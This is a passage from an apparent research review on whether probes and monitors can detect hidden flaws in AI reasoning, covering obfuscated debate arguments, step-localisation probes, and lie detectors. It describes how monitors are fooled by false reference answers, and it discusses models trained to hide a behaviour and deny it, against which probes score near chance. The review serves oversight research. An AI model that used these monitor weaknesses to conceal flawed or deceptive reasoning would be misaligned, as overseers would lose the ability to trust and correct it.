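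Substituting the answer's hidden states at every layer changed the models' verdict from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the answer in the text did so in 51% to 87% of cases. Substituting the hidden states only at the layer where the probe worked best changed 14% to 47% of verdicts. In a breakdown by flaw for three of the models, substituting the hidden states changed at least 40% of verdicts for every kind of flaw with enough cases to test.

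So the verdict on the reasoning depends causally on how the model represents the answer. But the models may not have noticed the flaws that the correct answer had hidden, since a wrong answer is reason enough to reject a solution. In one example, GPT-oss-20B had accepted a circular algebra solution full of invented axioms. After the substitution, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, but it still didn't object to the axioms.

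To isolate the conclusion's effect, researchers need to change it while keeping the reasoning sound. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, but did not examine hidden states. They collected 237 solutions that three AI models had written to hard physics questions. The errors were the models' own, and physicists and AI systems identified them. Other models then acted as monitors, reading each solution and reporting whether it contained an error and at which step.

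For 50 sound solutions, the team told seven monitors that a wrong answer was the known correct one. This made each solution's conclusion look false, although the solution itself had not changed. The monitors flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they had the true answer. Of the 199 new alarms, 165 cited a step in the reasoning rather than the final answer. The supplied answer implied that some step had failed, but the monitors had no sound basis for choosing one.

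In the reverse intervention, the team told the monitors that the wrong answers in 82 flawed solutions were correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact first wrong step when it had no reference answer. In 98 of these, it passed the solution after being given the false one. Claude Fable 5, one of the stronger monitors, flagged 83% of the flawed solutions with no reference answer and 19% with a false reference answer that matched the solution's.

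These results also show that a detector can score well without examining any reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues considered a rule that flags a solution exactly when its final answer is wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions it flags and the share of sound ones it passes, is 0.89. None of the eight monitors in the main comparison scored as high when reading the solutions without a reference answer. Yet the rule misses all 24 solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer, and it cannot locate errors.

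### Logical validity and plausibility

The confusion between reasoning and conclusion also appears inside models. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. If canines exist, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, even though its conclusion is false. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion, as in "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines."

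Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 1,280 such arguments. Half had true conclusions, which they call plausible, and half had false ones. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of the valid arguments with false conclusions. When it wrote out its reasoning first, that 61% rose to 93%.

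The team found a direction for validity by taking the difference between the model's average hidden state for arguments it called valid and its average for those it called invalid. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false. The cosine of two directions measures their similarity, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two main models, the cosine between validity and plausibility was between 0.48 and 0.64. For directions from two unrelated yes-or-no tasks, the cosine with validity was between −0.17 and 0.13.

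The overlap affects the models' judgements. Shifting the hidden states along the plausibility direction at certain late layers changed many of the models' judgements of validity, and shifting them along the validity direction changed judgements of truth. Models whose directions were more closely aligned also tended to be more biased. A probe for bad logic that relied on the shared part of these directions would therefore respond to false conclusions too. Writing out the reasoning greatly reduced the bias in the models' answers but did not significantly change how closely the directions aligned, so less biased answers do not guarantee that a probe can separate validity from truth.

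However, validity and plausibility can be separated inside the model. Bertolazzi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-32B's average hidden state over the whole validity task, subtracted its average for the plausibility task, and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's hidden states at one layer. The model's bias fell from 0.35 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means that plausibility has no effect and 1 means that it decides everything, while overall accuracy stayed at about 82%. The bias may come from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises and so true conclusions, but the team did not test this.

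A much smaller model also had signals that overlapped without being the same. Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model on number puzzles. At each point in an attempt, they looked for information about whether the target was still reachable without backtracking and about whether the final answer would be correct. The directions for these two signals had a cosine similarity of only around 0.5, even in the model components where they agreed best. Tracking both was useful because the model could reach a dead end, go back and still succeed. A probe trained on final outcomes would capture only part of the information about the current position.

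### Probes that learn the dataset

A probe can also detect something unrelated to the reasoning or the conclusion, such as the format of the task. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B has different representations for deduction, generalising from examples, and choosing the best explanation. The 750 problems came from three existing datasets, one for each kind of reasoning, and a linear probe identified the kind with 100% accuracy.

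But the datasets also differed in subject matter, wording and number of answer options. A probe trained to name the dataset was also 100% accurate, as expected, because the two sets of labels were identical. Sahoo and colleagues then removed from each hidden state whatever a linear model could predict from the dataset's name, the number of options and the length of the response. After that, a new probe was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

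This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each kind of reasoning came from only one dataset, so removing everything associated with the dataset also removed everything a linear probe could have used to identify the kind of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model had represented the three kinds perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence of distinct representations, but it leaves open whether they exist.

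The dataset of Sun and colleagues carries a similar risk. An AI model wrote the circular solutions, under instructions to use elaborate academic language, while the sound solutions mostly came from standard collections, so a probe could separate many of them by style alone. The team checked for this in the solutions with wrong answers by generating 240 new ones in the style of the originals, and five models still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them. The check did not cover the circular solutions used to train the probe.

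Random labels do not solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues retrained their probe on randomly assigned labels and found that its accuracy fell to chance, which they took as evidence that the original had learned genuine features of reasoning. This shows that the original probe was not just memorising its training examples. But random labels are unrelated to writing style and the model's verdict as well as to the reasoning, so the test cannot show which of the three the original probe used.

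A better control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control to test whether a probe relies only on how far along a chain of reasoning each hidden state is. It shuffles labels among states at the same position, so a control probe can succeed only by learning which positions have higher success rates. The real probe's advantage over this control must come from something else. For arguments, researchers could shuffle the labels "sound" and "flawed" only among arguments of similar style whose conclusions are equally true and on which the model gives the same verdict. If the real probe still outperformed the control, that would be much better evidence that it responds to the reasoning.

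Researchers can also build the separation into the training data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is taking a test. These reached nearly 100% accuracy by relying on formatting, so the study matched the lengths of the texts and trained a new probe on tests and ordinary requests in both formats. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) trained a truth probe on data in which a true answer was not always the likely one or the one the instructions called for. It separated true from false answers perfectly on three test sets designed to expose probes that confuse truth with likelihood or compliance with instructions.

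For reasoning, the equivalent is to vary whether the steps are sound independently of whether the conclusion is true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) provides short arguments with separate labels for validity and believability, which would suit this. Long arguments with false conclusions and no visible flaw are harder to find.

### False conclusions reached by steps that look sound

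Sun and colleagues mainly studied damaged solutions that reach true conclusions through visibly broken steps, whereas an obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through steps that all look sound. The table compares obfuscated arguments with the three sets of solutions in that study.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Steps look sound | Original solutions | Obfuscated arguments |
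| Steps visibly flawed | Damaged solutions | Solutions with wrong answers |

Every argument in the top right cell has a false conclusion and therefore contains a hidden flaw. If a probe fires on one of these arguments, it may be detecting the model's representation of that flaw, or it may be firing because the model represents the conclusion as false, even if it doesn't represent any step as flawed.

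In the factoring example, a probe trained on ordinary mathematical errors might fire when the argument concludes that *N* is prime, because the model has a primality test result showing that it is not. If the probe gave the same score whether the smaller prime factor was below or above *X*, the score would be a global signal that came from the conclusion, and it could not be used to tell which of the two claims was false.

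Existing results make this explanation plausible but do not establish it. Models reject faultless logic when the conclusion is false, and monitors find errors in sound physics when they believe the answer is wrong. But the convincing steps of an obfuscated argument might instead suppress the model's doubts about the conclusion, much as a correct answer can lead it to excuse bad steps. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger inside a model.

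No published experiment appears to have tested this reverse case by reading a model's hidden states while it processes a long argument with a false conclusion and no flaw that a reader can find. Among studies of hidden states, Bertolazzi and colleagues come closest. They used valid arguments for false conclusions, but with obviously false premises such as "all canines are cats". Among behavioural studies, Yeadon and colleagues come closest, since their monitors read sound steps and believed the conclusion was false, but they did not examine hidden states. The logic probe of Villuri and colleagues had no intermediate steps to assess. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, includes a test in which models try to prove false statements, but it scores only whether the model says that the statement is false, not the quality of the attempted proof.

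Researchers could test this directly by combining these methods. They could keep an argument fixed, give the model different information about whether its conclusion is true, and use a probe to read the hidden states at every step. If the probe's score changed with that information, the score would depend at least partly on the conclusion. They could also stop the argument before its last line, although a model can often guess where an argument is heading. They would also need to test honest arguments for true but surprising conclusions, because a probe that fired on those as well would be detecting implausibility.

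An alarm that responds only to the conclusion could still help a supervisor who doesn't know the answer, as long as the model represents the correct answer. But the alarm would be no better than the model's assessment of the answer, and it wouldn't help if the model that built the argument had no such assessment. It could also mislead anyone using it to find the flaw. When monitors took a sound solution's answer to be wrong, most of their new alarms named a particular step, so a readout that points to a step may still be responding to the conclusion.

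## Can the wrong step be located, by probes or by other means?

Researchers can often locate a wrong step when the mistake is visible in that step alone, such as a bad multiplication or an invented name. Finding the step that ruins a long argument is much harder. In the most direct test so far, individual probes trained to find that step from hidden states did no better than a rule based only on the argument's length. The errors in that test were also ordinary mistakes, so a method that finds them may still miss a flaw that nobody has located.

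### What counts as the wrong step

A probe can only learn to find what its training labels mark, and researchers mark different things. They usually mark the first step that does not follow from the question and the steps before it. People or strong language models supply these labels by reading the argument.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step that looks wrong may not be where the error is. Suppose a solver misreads "half as many" as "twice as many" in step 2 and concludes in step 6 that a family has 2.5 children. Someone checking the steps one at a time may stop at step 6, although its arithmetic is correct.

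Some failures have no wrong step of this kind, and in others it is the first step. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined the failures of a model that solved about 28% of its problems. Only 32.9% of the failures contained a false equation that the researchers could locate, and in about half of those it was the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a correct beginning that a repair could keep.

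*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, defines the wrong step by its consequences instead. The researchers cut a solution off after step *t* and let the model continue from there several times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates V(*t*), the chance of success from that point. Because a solution can go astray and recover, they then take the best chance still to come:

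B(*t*) = the largest of V(*t*), V(*t*+1), …, V(*T*), where *T* is the last step.

The *unrecoverable step* is the first one at which B(*t*) is 0.1 or less. For example, suppose the success rates after steps 0 to 5 are 60%, 50%, 5%, 40%, 0% and 0%. The solution nearly fails at step 2 but recovers at step 3, so the unrecoverable step is step 4. This gives three types of failure:

- A *capability gap* is a wrong solution that was unrecoverable from the start, because the model almost never solves the problem.
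- A *single-step failure* was recoverable at first and became unrecoverable partway through.
- A *near miss* stayed recoverable to the end, but the model still gave a wrong answer.

An invalid step and an unrecoverable step can easily be different steps. A model may write an invalid step, notice the error two steps later and fix it. Or it may start a hard integral with a valid substitution from which it never reaches the answer.

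The flaw in an obfuscated argument is closer to an invalid step than to an unrecoverable one. In the factoring argument, the flaw is whichever claim about the factors of *N* is false, regardless of what a model would write next. There may be no unrecoverable step, because a model that can run a primality test could run one after any line and conclude that *N* is composite. The argument would then be a near miss by the definition above. However, labels for invalid steps come from readers who can see the error, and nobody can see it in an obfuscated argument. To label the step, researchers would have to know the flaw in some other way, for instance by choosing the primes themselves.

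### Hidden states and the unrecoverable step

Subhnil and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Each model wrote 144,000 solutions. The 4B model got 28,699 wrong, and the 8B model got 24,871 wrong. To label the wrong solutions, the team sampled eight or sixteen continuations from about 60% of the steps.

Their *confidence probe* is a small neural network that reads the hidden states at each step and predicts whether the final answer will be right. Like the probe of Yuan and colleagues, it was trained on one label per solution, so it targets a global signal. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's gains over this classifier fall short of the 0.05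 margin the team set in advance.

The probe also missed some types of failure far more often than others. In the table, a wrong solution counts as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Failure type | Share of wrong solutions, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of wrong solutions, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 72% | 53% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 39% | 71% | 38% | 81% |
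| Near miss | 5% | 49% | 9% | 47% |

Miss rates are high partly because at least 80% of all solutions were right, so a well-calibrated probe starts with a high estimate that any given solution is right. That does not explain why the probe missed single-step failures more often than near misses. After adjusting for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, the team still found a gap of 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model. Perhaps a model shows no further uncertainty as it develops its wrong approach after the unrecoverable step, but still shows some in a near miss. If so, the result is discouraging for probing obfuscated arguments, which also read smoothly after the flaw.

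A different probe on the same hidden states, trained on the success rates of the sampled continuations as well as on final answers, reversed the order of single-step failures and near misses. At 8B, the confidence probe gave the single-step failure a higher chance of being right than the near miss 76% of the time, while the other probe did so only 40% of the time. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the training labels may not be the only cause. Still, the reversal shows that a high score from one probe does not directly measure how confident the model is.

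To test whether hidden states reveal where the unrecoverable step is, the team needed a baseline that ignores them. Unrecoverable steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through a solution, so a rule that always picks the step at the same fraction of the solution's length does quite well. For the 4B model, it lands within two steps of the unrecoverable step in 46.9% of 2,289 test cases.

The *pointer probe* reads the finished solution and picks a step. The team trained it ten times on 8,971 solutions with the unrecoverable step marked, five times with each of two weightings for a side task that it learned at the same time. Its average score was 46.3% with one weighting and 45.2% with the other, and none of the ten runs beat the length rule. But averaging the outputs of the five probes with the first weighting beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0). With the other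 weighting, the gain was 1.7 points, which could be chance. For the 8B model, the team tested only a probe that estimates the chance of success at every step, and it scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the length rule.

Even a hit only narrows the flaw's location to five neighbouring steps. Each step is at least 400 tokens long, so someone would still have to search about 2,000 tokens or more.

The confidence probe's scores only faintly indicated the location of the unrecoverable step. For the 8B model, the probe's estimate was 3.5 percentage points lower at that step than elsewhere in the same solution, but most of that difference came from the step's position. Compared with other steps at a similar depth, the drop was only half a point for the 8B model and undetectable for the 4B model.

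Subhnil and colleagues describe two problems with their own test, and they do not conclude that the hidden states lack the information. Because of an error in how they stored token positions, each reading came from up to 512 tokens before the end of its step. For about half of the solutions, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because they rest on at most sixteen continuations at roughly every second step. When the team relabelled 815 of the single-step failures with more continuations, 84 turned out to be a different type of failure. The team thinks the labels are the bigger problem, because the averaged probes did find something beyond length. Nobody knows how high a perfect probe would score against such labels.

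A probe that monitors an argument while the model is writing it also cannot always tell whether a step is unrecoverable. That depends on the best chance of recovery still to come, which may depend on tokens the model has not yet sampled. When it does, no function of the text so far can determine the answer, however much training data there is. The pointer probe avoids this limit because it reads finished solutions.

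### A detector that is told which steps are right

Alvarez and Baheri (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, which looks for the first invalid step. They average the hidden states over each step's tokens and treat the sequence of averages as a path. The path should be smooth while the reasoning is correct and jump suddenly at the first error. They built two detectors to find this jump. The *teacher* uses the steps' correctness labels even during testing, so it can't be used in practice. The *student* learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone.

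The table shows how often each detector identified the exact step that was wrong in two collections of mathematical solutions. The last column gives results for detectors trained only on other collections. Token entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's next-token prediction and can be computed without hidden states.

| Detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K | PRM800K, after training on other collections |
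|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 68.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Student | 34.4% | 92.9% | 9.7% |
| Linear probe | 24.4% | 68.8% | not reported |
| Token entropy | 46.3% | 43.8% | not reported |

Alvarez and Baheri see the teacher's score as evidence that the hidden states contain a signal of the first error, even if the student cannot fully extract it. But the teacher's method uses part of the answer. It averages the hidden states of the steps labelled right in the solution being scored, then measures every step relative to that average. Since all steps after the first error count as wrong, the average covers exactly the steps before the error.

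Steps that went into an average lie closer to it than steps that did not, even when the hidden states carry no information. If the states were pure noise and four steps came before the error, the average squared distance from the centre would be 5/3 as large for the later steps as for those four. If only one step came before the error, its distance would be zero. This effect could also explain why the teacher's scores held up when it moved between Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Running the teacher on random vectors would show how much of the 68.7% comes from this effect.

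The student does not have this advantage, and on ProcessBench it did worse than token entropy. It scored 92.9% on PRM800K, but the people who labelled that collection stopped at the first wrong step. If the solutions also ended there in this experiment, the first error was always the last step, and a network that reads the whole solution could find it by position. The drop to 9.7% after training on other collections suggests that the student had learned something peculiar to PRM800K. It also transferred poorly between language models, finding the first error about 75% of the time in the model it was trained on but only 27% to 35% of the time in the other two.

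Subhnil and colleagues tried a similar geometric measure that did not use labels for which steps were right. They measured how far each step's hidden state was from those in correct solutions to the same problem. This distance picked out the unrecoverable step with an AUROC of about 0.55, whereas the step's position alone scored between 0.63 and 0.74. They were looking for a different kind of wrong step, so the two results do not contradict each other, but neither shows that geometry alone can locate an error.

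Alvarez and Baheri also prove that their approach works whenever the first error causes a large enough jump compared with the correct steps before it. They acknowledge that no such detector is guaranteed to work if the model's hidden states look the same at the error as they do during correct reasoning. A builder that cannot tell its wrong step from its right ones may well produce such states.

### Slips in calculation and invented names

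Other methods do find individual errors, and they all detect a difference in the model's own processing at the point where it goes wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) examined how a model computes each step. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, components that do approximately the same job but break it down into features that people can often interpret. For every step, they traced which features influenced the output and by how much, which produced a map of the computation called an *attribution graph*. A classifier then judged whether the step was correct from properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how strongly.

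The table gives the AUROC for picking out wrong steps. The middle column is for the best of several scores based on the model's output probabilities, and the last column is for the better of two probes on the step's average hidden state.

| Task | Attribution graph | Output probabilities | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| True/false expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
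| School word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The probes were close to chance on the same arithmetic steps that the graphs classified well. The way a model computes a step can therefore contain information about an error even when a probe on its hidden states detects almost none of it. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the pointer probe's failure.

The task was also easier than the one Subhnil and colleagues set. On the two artificial tasks, each step was a single operation such as 15 + 7 = 22, which a simple program could label with certainty. On word problems, where a larger language model supplied the labels, the graph's advantage over output probabilities shrank to 0.07.

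In one case, Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct an error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and the team found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched it off and reran the step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are individual examples, but they show that the graph can reveal a cause of the error as well as its location.

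The method is too slow for routine use and raises many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it would also have to flag 37% of the right ones, or about 370 steps in a thousand-step argument. For word problems, it would have to flag 80% of the right steps. It also has to be retrained for each kind of task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 0.46 on true/false expressions, slightly worse than guessing.

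The model in these tests knew how to do each operation but sometimes made mistakes, whereas a model can build an obfuscated argument without making a mistake of that kind. If it follows Barnes's recipe, it asserts many claims that it can't judge, and it presumably computes the false ones in much the same way as the true ones. An attribution graph might then show that the model was guessing, but it would show this at nearly every step.

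Researchers can also locate invented facts. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for every such item in thousands of long answers and label those it could not confirm. To test the labelling, the team inserted 904 known errors into Wikipedia passages. The process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items.

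For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe separated invented items from real ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. Fine-tuning the model slightly along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real items, this version caught 72% of the invented ones.

The probes worked almost as well on text written by other models, typically scoring 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A supervisor could therefore use a different model to check a builder's text. The result also suggests that the probes mostly respond to something any well-informed model can recognise in the text, such as an unfamiliar name, rather than to private knowledge of the model that wrote it.

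Obeso and colleagues note that many factual errors involve real things in a false relation. If a sentence credits a real discovery to the wrong scientist, it contains no invented item to flag. Steps in an obfuscated argument are more like these errors. In the argument about the two pipes, Bernoulli's principle and everything else the argument mentions are real, so the mistake must lie in how the argument applies or combines them. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.88 at detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which contain no names to check. But the team judged each solution by the highest probe score anywhere in it, so they measured a global signal and did not test whether the highest score fell on the error.

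### Sampling from each step

Repeated sampling can find an unrecoverable step without access to hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that samples continuations from a few points in a solution, then repeatedly halves the range that could contain the step. Halving works because the highest chance of success still to come never rises from one step to the next. For the 4B model, the search came within two steps of the labelled step in 80.4% of cases, sampling from only 6.6 points per solution.

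That figure is not comparable with the pointer probe's 46.3%, because the search used the same stored samples that had produced the labels. The result shows that checking a few well-chosen points can replace a full scan, but it gives little evidence about whether the scan itself was right. When the team compared the labels with a more thorough round of sampling, those based on sixteen continuations agreed 75% of the time, and those based on eight agreed 64%.

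Sampling also requires someone to score the continuations. A supervisor who already knew the conclusion was false could count how many continuations reject it. But a builder arguing for the conclusion would keep defending it from every point, so an honest copy of the model would have to continue the argument instead. If that copy could tell by other means that the conclusion was false, it would reject the conclusion from every point, and the success rate would never drop.

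Researchers can also test a single hidden state by copying it into another run. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas had two models reason step by step, then copied hidden states from that reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B produced the right answer. Linear probes predicted which states would do so, with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80. Some states from chains that ended in a wrong answer also produced the right one. The test labels every token, but a state may fail because its token carries little information, so failure does not show that the reasoning is wrong at that token.

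Knowing where the error lies may not help much in rescuing an answer. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, steered models during reasoning by mixing their predictions with those of the same models before post-training. Steering at a point picked by a detector worked about as well as steering at a random point. Either the exact location was unimportant for this kind of rescue, or the detector had not found it. The token probabilities of the failed attempts did help predict which problems the model could solve just by trying again.

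### Recognising a flaw and describing it

The most obvious way to locate the wrong step is to ask the model where it went wrong. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared language models' ability to judge whether an answer was flawed with their ability to write a critique describing the flaw. They found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. The models might have been unable to put that knowledge into words, or might not have done so even though they could. A third possibility is that a model can tell an answer is bad without having any information about what is wrong with it, as the builder of an obfuscated argument can.

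Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. The best models of the time struggled to find logical mistakes even in clear-cut cases, but could often correct them once told where they were. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a student's wrong solution together with a correct one. Comparing the two answers is enough to show that the student went wrong, but the models still had trouble finding the student's first error.

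*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found that models located their own errors more accurately when they wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts than as ordinary continuous text. Eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters wrote one complete thought at a time. If the answer was wrong, the model had to name its first wrong thought, go back to the point before it and try again. The advantage in locating errors, measured using three stronger models as a reference, grew with the size of the model. When an outside check told the models which answers were wrong, the method raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

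*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), by the same team, used these self-reported locations for training. After a failed attempt, the model returns to just before the step it reports as its first wrong one, tries several new continuations and learns from the results. This worked better than returning to a random point, and on programming problems the model learned two to three times as fast. The locations therefore carry information, unlike the points singled out in the steering experiment. They were not always right, and the model succeeded nearly twice as often when the text before the chosen point was free of errors.

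In their study of structured reasoning, Samanta and colleagues attribute earlier failures of self-correction largely to models' poor ability to detect wrong answers. Without an outside check, existing methods can introduce more errors than they fix. By contrast, a model that builds an obfuscated argument already has the information that its conclusion is false, but lacks the location of the flaw.

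Stronger models now find ordinary errors well enough that researchers rely on them for labels, as Theron did with Claude Opus 5.5. The gap that Saunders and colleagues described therefore seems to have narrowed for mistakes that a careful reader can verify. It may have narrowed less for obfuscated arguments, because a better model can also build arguments whose flaws are harder to find.

### Models trained to score steps

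A *process reward model* is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Developers use these models to choose between solutions or to reward good reasoning during training. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, and showed that a model trained on step judgements chose correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on final answers.

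Human labels are expensive, so some developers generate labels by sampling instead. Math-Shepherd, for example, rates a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. A scorer trained on these labels learns to find steps from which the model is likely to fail, whereas one trained on human labels learns to find invalid steps.

In 2024 Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which experts marked the first error. Most step scorers of the time generalised poorly to problems harder than those in their training data, and they did worse than general-purpose models prompted to check each step.

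Obfuscated arguments would cause problems for scorers trained on either human or sampled labels. A human annotator who cannot see the flaw will mark the flawed step as correct, and a scorer trained on that label will learn to accept such steps. Sampled labels do not require anyone to see the flaw, but they measure whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given step, and an honest copy might do so from any step, including the flawed one.

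Researchers could instead train a scorer on arguments whose flaws they have learned by other means. If factoring is hard, this cannot fully work for the factoring argument, but it might work for arguments in physics. Experts could spend weeks on an argument that a judge has ten minutes to read. If they found the mistakes in enough of these arguments, a scorer trained on their labels might learn to find mistakes that the judge would miss.

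## What is visible inside a model that argues for something it does not believe?

Language models usually carry an internal signal of a lie when a prompt tells them to lie. The signal is less reliable when they were trained to lie. A model that builds an obfuscated argument is closer to these models than to one that makes an honest mistake in mathematics, because it defends a conclusion it knows to be false. However, nearly all of the evidence comes from single statements that the model could have corrected, and none comes from a model building an argument whose flaw it cannot find.

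### Debating against a measured belief

Most debate experiments assign the wrong answer to one side and treat that side as the liar, but a model that defends a wrong answer it believes is not lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured what models believed before having them debate.

They put 300 questions without a settled answer, mostly moral dilemmas, to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145. The models then debated each other in pairs, with three turns each, in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model argued both for and against its own beliefs.

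All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare individual arguments by the same model, without telling it which side the model believed, GPT-5 mostly preferred the arguments that went against the model's belief. It rated these arguments as clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

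The first result is weaker evidence than it seems that lying is hard. On average, 84.5% of the judge's verdicts on a question gave the same answer, regardless of which models were debating and which side each argued. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, the side arguing for its own belief would tend to win even when both sides argued equally well. The second result would fit that explanation.

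Models also argued against their beliefs even when they could choose their side. In some of these debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone likely to hold the opposite opinion to the model's. The models often switched to the judge's supposed view, which they rarely did without the description.

Carro and colleagues found that arguments for and against a model's belief differ in style, so a probe of a debater's hidden states could tell them apart without detecting the belief. They did not read hidden states themselves, and the moral dilemmas they used have no wrong step to find.

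### A prover that barely changed

In theory, a prover in prover-estimator debate gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument if both players play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether language models learn to play well.

They used QuALITY, a reading test with passages several thousand words long. The prover defended an answer to a question about the passage, and larger commercial models judged the last subclaim in place of a human. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The estimator trained at every step on the squared difference between its probabilities and the verdicts, while the prover trained by reinforcement learning at every fifth step.

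Neither player learned much. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its outputs barely changed from the original model's. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%. Such estimates would be right if nobody could judge the subclaims, as in Barnes's recipe, but the estimator's prompt included the passage the subclaims were about. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better after 120 training steps, which took four days.

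According to Guan and Hou's abstract, the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or were uninformative. The results support only the second description, because the prover barely changed and so cannot have learned to exploit much.

In their abstract, Guan and Hou also mention an analysis of the models' representations using PCA and t-SNE, two methods for plotting long vectors as points in two dimensions, but they report no results from it. Such a plot could show, for example, that hidden states from true and false subclaims form separate clusters, but not what separates them. Connecting a cluster with flaws would require debates in which the flaws were known. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they built no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. So small models can fail to learn the protocol, but it remains unknown whether a prover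 that did learn it would obfuscate.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Research on lie detection is more relevant to this question because it examines models' hidden states. Researchers usually count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on two kinds of models. The first kind consisted of 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that answered trivia questions after prompts encouraged them to lie. The second consisted of 13 models trained to behave in some hidden way and deny it. One of these assumed that the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

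A model trained to deny something may have learned the denial as a reflex, without believing the opposite. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They checked their own models with new tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb takes a feminine ending if the speaker is a woman. The newer of their two base models used the gender it had learned in 78% of these tasks.

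The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
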